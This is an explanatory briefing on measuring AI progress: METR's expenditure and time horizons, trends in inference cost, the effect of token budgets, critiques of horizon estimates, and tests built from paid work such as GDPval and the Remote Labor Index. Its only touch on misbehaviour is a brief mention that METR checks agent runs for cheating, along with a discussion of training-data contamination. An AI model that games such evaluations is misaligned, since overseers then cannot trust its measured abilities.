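To draw the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who estimated that six of their improvements together took about 140 hours and sped up training by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for other improvements to estimate that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six agents up to $10,000 each and had them start from a record set in March 2026.

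Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
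| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest assumed cost GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. A briefer should therefore quote the horizon as a range, or use it only to say that the newer models clearly beat the older ones.

The figures also count improvements that the contest would not have accepted. Its maintainer judged that changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to adopt. On the other hand, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of those experiments. METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

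METR concluded that agents working alone had little effect on the contest's progress, because people had put an estimated $250,000 of work into it. The study did not measure what people achieve with an agent's help, and it predates several stronger models. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 doubles Opus 4.8's result on another test, Frontier-Bench, at a lower cost per task. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined.

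### Why AI gets cheaper and the bill goes up

If AI becomes ten times cheaper every year, a company that keeps doing the same work to the same standard and always switches to the cheapest adequate model would see its AI bill fall by 90% next year. A company that always buys the best model could see its bill rise. An executive who hears only that AI becomes ten times cheaper every year may expect the 90% fall in both cases.

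Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price available at the time, from archived pages of the Artificial Analysis website. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, excluding any model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one.

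| Benchmark | Annual fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for programming includes 1, so those data are consistent with no fall in price. The rate also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

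Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Only five to seven models per benchmark held the record during the period, so the exact rates are uncertain. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computation falls to a tenth, and a new record requires 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

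Higher spending accounted for much of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores rose only about half as fast. Spending made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

#### Ninefold or 900-fold

Epoch AI had earlier found much faster price falls, of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It took past models' scores on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. But GPT-4 had answered only 33% of these four-option science questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, so the 40-fold figure doesn't show how fast the price of expert-level science fell.

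The steepest price declines come from short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o on the same questions fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, a trend based on only four models. Epoch AI's line fitted to those seven months gives a roughly 900-fold fall when extended to a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest drops were recent and might not continue.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to measuring the whole cost of a benchmark run. Epoch AI compared prices per token, which doesn't account for newer models using more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also had far more models per benchmark and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

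Even estimates that count every token can differ widely. Erol and colleagues found that the cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME problems, which is about 25-fold and 3-fold a year. Those rates apply only to the part of the cost above the floor in their fitted curve. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Artificial Analysis made the less precise claim that a given level of intelligence becomes 10 to 100 times cheaper within six to eighteen months, which could mean anything from a 5-fold to a 10,000-fold fall in a year.

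For a multi-year budget, a 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in cost per task is a better-supported assumption than any of the larger numbers, provided the required standard of performance stays the same.

#### The top of the market in 2026

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index at $3.25 for Claude Fable 5 and $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 60 on the index and Opus 4.8 scored 56. Fable 5 therefore cost 83% more per task for a score four points higher, which may be worth paying for in some kinds of work but not in others.

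Researchers disagree about how long high prices at the frontier will last. Ord argues that reliance on inference creates a persistent cost burden, because companies pay for inference at every use but can spread the cost of training over all their customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so what is expensive today may soon be affordable. Both can be right, because each new record in capability can be expensive at first and become cheap later.

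A rising cost per task may also reflect larger tasks, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. Suppose a company's average cost per task rises from $1 to $20. If the model is still doing the same small repairs, the company is paying 20 times as much for better results. But if the model now completes projects that would take a programmer 20 times as long, its cost relative to a programmer's hasn't changed.

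### What larger budgets reveal

A benchmark score measured at one budget is only one point on the curve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) investigates how much evaluations miss at the usual budgets. In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

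| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on SWE-bench Pro is small partly because testers already allow a lot of computation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, however, barely moved even with over 600 times the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

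The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on HLE varied widely between models. The scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. On HLE, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. As with pass@2, the higher figure is fair only for work that a program can check.

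Raising the token budget has a large effect in cybersecurity. In AISI's joint study with Irregular, about 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60, so an ordinary hobbyist could afford to get these results.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

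Token limits also affect how fast progress appears. AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

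This may not hold for every kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, while token savings were uneven. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token.

A score is incomplete without the budget used to achieve it. An official worried about a hostile state needs to know what a model can do with a very large budget, while one worried about petty criminals needs the score at $10 or $100. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, briefers should report it as a lower limit on what the model can do.

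### Four ways to make AI look cheap

Price per token is the easiest cost to look up but often the least useful. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, while another costs $2 per million and uses 500,000. The second model's tokens are 80% cheaper, but the task costs $1.00 with it and $0.20 with the first. Differences in task cost are often large for agents, which may take 20 to 100 turns per task, according to the Artificial Analysis talk. An agent may also reread its earlier work at each turn, usually at a discounted "cached" rate. Artificial Analysis started including these cached tokens in its cost figures in June 2026.

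Subsidised prices are another problem, because a supplier can withdraw a discount. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models listed at $0, which they took to be promotional offers. They also analysed open-weight models separately, since any company can host these, and the resulting competition should keep prices close to running costs. The price of a fixed AIME score fell 4.7-fold a year among open-weight models, compared with 11.7-fold overall, so some of the overall fall may reflect lower profit margins. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a roughly threefold annual fall to better methods.

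A seller can also leave out the cost of failed attempts by quoting the average cost of a successful one. The model that costs $2 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time would then appear to cost $2 per task, when each correct answer costs $5 on average.

Leaving out the cost of supervision can matter even more. If checking each attempt costs $10, that model costs $30 per correct answer, of which $25 pays for human time. A 90% cut in the AI's price would lower the total only to $25.50. METR recommends counting every cost, including that of any experiments the agent runs. GDPval, a test based on professional work, includes expert review and rework in its cost comparisons.

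### When to lead with cost

Cost is the right headline metric when the reader is deciding whether to adopt AI for a particular job. The briefing should compare the full cost of an acceptable result from AI with the current cost of the same result from staff or contractors. The AI figure should come from a trial on the organisation's own tasks, since cost-of-pass varies so much with the work. Where nobody can check the output and an error would be expensive, the success rate should come first. If an undetected mistake costs $1,000, the model that fails 60% of the time causes an average loss of $600 per task and the one that fails 10% of the time causes a loss of $100, a difference far larger than the few dollars between their prices.

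Cost also helps judge how widely an ability will spread. Suppose only the best model can do a certain task, at a cost of $10,000. If the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the task will cost $100 to $400 in two years, which far more people can afford. At the 1.7-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest band of scores, it would still cost about $3,500.

How widely a capability spreads depends on access as well as price. A company can refuse to serve a customer, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

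Cost per task is a poor headline metric when a model gains a new ability. AISI built a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A security official mainly needs to know that a model can now finish the attack, because a well-funded attacker would pay many times the current price. Cost per task is also a poor general measure of progress. Prices may fall because suppliers are competing, and a model that solves a problem no earlier model could may look like a step backwards on a chart that shows only dollars per task.

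## Task-horizon length

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant in the real world. An official who asks whether a model can finish a 20-hour cyberattack is already judging AI by task length, and an executive who can't interpret an ECI score of 154 knows what five hours of work is. However, the familiar unit can also lead people to read more into the number than METR measured.

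### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, and the January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person a few seconds. Another 157, from a collection called HCAST, are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity jobs that take from about a minute to 30 hours. The other five are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

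METR then times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people needed one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together, or two hours. An ordinary average would give 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest person would count for more. Where METR has no reliable human time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

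Next, the model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR's research note of March 2026 sets out the formula, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. With β = 0.6, the cut is about a third. A computer searches for the *h* and β that best match the model's results. The tasks belong to about 80 families, and METR reduces the weight of large families so that four variants of one job count as two tasks.

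Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

A model's task horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 16 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.6 hours.

| Required success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 161 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
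| 90% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 27 seconds |

These values are realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope close to 0.6. A company that can accept at most one failure in five should therefore plan around the 70-minute horizon.

#### Why the 80% figure is less solid than it looks

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very hard tasks can change the 80% horizon, and results on very easy ones can change the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. In the original record, occasional failures on easy tasks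 had made the curve slope more gently, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

The bottom row of the table is calculated, not measured. METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of the tasks, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

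#### What "half the time" means

A 50% success rate at a given task length reflects a mix of tasks the model always solves, tasks it never solves, and tasks it solves some of the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

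Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a task therefore helps less than it would if each attempt were a separate coin toss.

### From 170 tasks to a working week

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, so their old and new estimates can be compared directly.

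| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with human timings | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 (95% interval) | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
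| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

Both columns cover the same three named models, and the sets of models behind the doubling times mostly overlap. METR had also moved to new testing software, but it attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's by 57%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Someone comparing a doubling time published in 2025 with one from 2026 could therefore mistake a change in the test for an acceleration in AI.

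Even the larger suite soon had too few hard tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February. After correcting a statistical mistake in early March, it put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but still concluded that her forecast had been much too low. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though Cotra counted only four that it solved reliably. With so few failures, a small change in results could change the estimate a lot. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a notice that measurements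 above 16 hours were unreliable.

The shortage of human timings is most serious for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had them, and experts or METR staff estimated the times for the other 26. Cost is an obvious obstacle. METR paid the people it timed for HCAST $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and some of the attempts would probably fail.

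Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite for their November 2026 update. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

That is roughly 110 days, or tenfold a year. It is much shorter than the original seven months, but it falls between the 89 and 131 days that METR had calculated in January for two starting dates. The new figure is consistent with the recent pace continuing and doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up again. A briefer who quotes a doubling time should state the period it covers and the version of the task suite.

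### Tasks that need judgement

Automatic scoring limits which tasks can be used to measure a horizon, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research idea is worth a year of someone's time. Developers also use automatically checkable tasks for reinforcement learning, so models may have improved most on the kind of work in METR's original suite.

METR therefore added some judgement-heavy tasks to its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

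These results are a strong reason not to describe a model with a one-week horizon as able to do a week of a researcher's job. They are weaker evidence about how far behind the models are, because a count of zero could mean that the models nearly met the standard or that they were nowhere close. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

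### What a horizon does not mean

Kwa published a list of corrections in January 2026 because he thought many people overstated the precision of METR's work and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, not to how long a model works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that runs unattended all weekend hasn't shown that it has a 48-hour horizon, because it might have spent the weekend on something a person could do in an hour. Completing many short tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon either, because METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

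A manager also can't hand over every job shorter than the horizon. Suppose the model with the 16-hour horizon takes on 100 jobs that would each take a person 1.6 hours. It will fail about 20 of them, and someone has to find out which. Kwa says some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially where errors are costly and hard to spot. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if people step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

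METR designs its tasks so that people need little background, and it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An experienced employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

Horizons differ widely between fields. In METR's follow-up work, horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. If that gap still held, a 16-hour software horizon would correspond to a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes for visual computer use. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for a physical task, making coffee, at about two minutes.

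The metric may not work in some fields, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. He couldn't explain the result, since price should be a reasonable proxy for hours of work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, other researchers found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that is right, a headline time horizon for "office work" would have little meaning.

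Kwa's last warning is that very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. It is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole project alone. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person that could answer this question.

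He still stands by the long-run trend on software and research tasks. An error that would ruin the estimate for one model matters much less to a trend across horizons that range from seconds to hours.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 models. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

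Across the whole suite, the time humans needed for a task was a good predictor of how hard it was for models, but tasks of about 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks of about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the revised estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the finding of exponential growth.

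Kwa had already accepted that a more flexible curve would be better. METR kept the simple curve partly so that people could understand it and partly because it had too few tasks to estimate a more complicated shape. METR later fitted a separate flexible curve to each model, but these curves predicted new results no better than the simple one. Nguyen and Fithian improved on the simple curve by giving all the models one shared shape, which needs less data than fitting each model separately.

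Nguyen and Fithian also rated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these ratings were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to general software ability than to literal hours. "Twice the horizon" describes task length and doesn't mean "twice as capable". They also see no reason why tasks longer than those in the current suite should follow the same line, so a jump from one week to one month could be much easier or harder than one from one hour to four.

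Horizon estimates for the newest models depend most on how the data are analysed. In the METR note, the highest 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 across a range of reasonable curves was about one and a half times the lowest. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has published with solutions cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the AI research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and the model didn't seem to have memorised the research problems, so the drop may just show how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

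### The people behind the hours

METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for error in the human times, which are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those with overestimated times, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

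*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) calculates how this uncertainty affects the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

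Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that someone abandons after six hours may take longer than six hours to finish. Kwa had explained that METR left these attempts out because people often failed for unrelated reasons. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, that could also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did, and has asked METR for the data.

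#### "Against the METR graph"

Witkin makes the harshest criticism in *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. He argues that METR's data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task in the original suite. Hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly, and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed. When METR compared outside contractors with its own engineers on real problems from its own software, the engineers, who knew the code, were 5 to 18 times faster.

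Witkin also points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. That result is from early 2025, when the best models had horizons of around an hour, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. But it supports his broader point that results on clean tasks overstate AI's abilities.

METR did not comment before the article appeared, but its publications address several of the points. It agrees that its human times probably overstate how long a task would take an expert who knows the project. Witkin was also concerned that models had seen the answers in training. When METR excluded its published tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. Models could still have seen answers published elsewhere online, and Witkin estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite have public solutions.

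If every estimate of human completion time were ten times too long, correcting them would shrink all the horizons tenfold but leave the doubling time unchanged. This is the usual defence of the trend. Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform, since expertise may save far more time on a long task than on a short one. Uneven errors of this kind would slow the trend, but by less than he implies. Suppose one-minute tasks are timed correctly, 1,000-minute tasks really take 250 minutes, and the error grows smoothly in between. Models that appear to have gone from one minute to 1,000 have then made about eight doublings instead of ten, so a doubling time of four months becomes five. For it to become eight, the 1,000-minute tasks would have to take only about 32 minutes.

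His criticism therefore weakens claims about hours ("AI can now do a week's work") much more than it weakens the claim that horizons on this kind of task have grown exponentially.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models handle their own staff's work, and the resulting horizons are far shorter than those from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at an 80% success rate, using METR's scale for the benchmark horizons. Naam puts the best models' benchmark horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google when Naam uses benchmark estimates matched to the companies'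 own models.

The smaller gaps are the fairer comparison because they don't mix differences between models with differences between kinds of work. The 26.7-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with METR's November update. At a slope of 0.6, it would imply a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, but the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about one week. If that week means 40 hours and is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 4 hours at a slope of 0.6 and 10 hours at a slope of 1. Those are 20 and 50 times OpenAI's internal figure, so a 33-fold gap is plausible.

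But the two sides of the comparison are different quantities. For the benchmark side, Naam uses horizons converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly. The horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, and the scores of leading models have uncertainty ranges of seven or eight points, so the horizon at the top of a range is almost three times the horizon at the bottom.

The human hours may also be measured differently. METR times outsiders, while a company would probably judge a task by how long its own staff take. If insiders are 5 to 18 times faster, as METR's engineers were on their own code, a task METR counts as two hours would take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. That adjustment would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. METR's comparison was small, so this range is rough, but the choice of whose time to count could explain a large part of the gap.

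Real work also includes requests that fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information or an idea that can't work. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such requests, even though they don't change the model's capability. For example, the model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. If 15% of requests at every length were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall to about 9 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

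Naam is still right that the benchmark horizon leaves out vague requests, missing context and exacting colleagues. These are part of most jobs, and an employer has to deal with them whether or not they are the model's fault. His data are good evidence against converting METR's hours directly into hours of staff time saved, but they don't show that METR's chart is wrong about performance on well-specified software tasks.

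Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This may matter more than the size of the gap, because a constant difference in how the two sides count hours wouldn't affect growth rates. But four months is a short test. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon should only have slightly more than doubled, and staff may have given the models harder work as they improved. Anthropic has not published comparable data. If OpenAI's internal horizon is still growing slowly after another year while the benchmark horizon keeps doubling, it will be much harder to explain the gap as a difference in how hours are counted.

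## Economic-value measures

METR's hours apply to well-specified tasks, and data from OpenAI's and Google's staff suggest that such tasks leave out much of a real job. Economic measures are meant to reflect real jobs more closely by tracking what AI's work is worth to somebody. But people use "economic value" for four different quantities, and a single firm, such as an accounting firm with 1,000 staff, can have a very different figure for each.

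| Quantity | Definition | Figure for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tested success | The share of sample tasks, of a kind people are paid for, on which a model meets a professional standard | 85% |
| Spending | The money that customers pay for AI or that investors put into it | $300,000 a year |
| Use | The number of people or firms using AI at a stated frequency | 600 staff monthly, 100 daily |
| Productivity | The change in output per hour worked, compared with the same work without AI | About 0.5% |

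The 0.5% figure assumes that the 100 daily users each save two hours of a 40-hour week and spend them on equally useful work, which comes to 200 hours out of 40,000. A supplier would probably quote the 85% or the 600 monthly users, but the firm's finance director would care most about the 0.5%.

### Tests built from paid work

Two tests dominate this area, and their results point in opposite directions.

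#### GDPval

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the starting point for its design, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (*GDPval*, 2025). Within these sectors, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all.

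Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a quote for medical equipment, and another is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. The model receives a request, often with reference files, and must produce a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

Other professionals from the same occupation compare unlabeled versions by the model and a human expert. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's version or call it a tie. In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% on a subset of 220 tasks.

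Reporting the result to a decimal place overstates its precision. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some could probably guess which version came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself. Presentation also strongly affected the results. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and its formatting.

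By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). These scores combine wins and ties, so they can hide differences in how often models win outright. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.2 scored 71%, but GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright and GPT-5.2 won 50%.

GDPval may already be close to losing its usefulness as a headline metric. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it left GDPval out of its results tables and featured harder tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%. Artificial Analysis still ranks new models on GDPval tasks, but it uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing models with one another. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the top three models score 1866, 1857 and 1856, each plus or minus about 26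 points, so their order means little. The scale is set by fixing one DeepSeek model at 1600 and has no human reference point, so a board can't use a rising score to judge how AI compares with its staff.

#### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 whole projects that people had already completed, collected mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost $143,991 in total.

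Three evaluators judge each AI submission, and the majority decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work. The share that passes is called the automation rate. The best agent in the first results, a commercial product called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed five each. Nearly half of all submissions were poor quality and more than a third were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

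Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The 94% is high at least partly because almost every submission failed, and two people who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI submissions become more complex.

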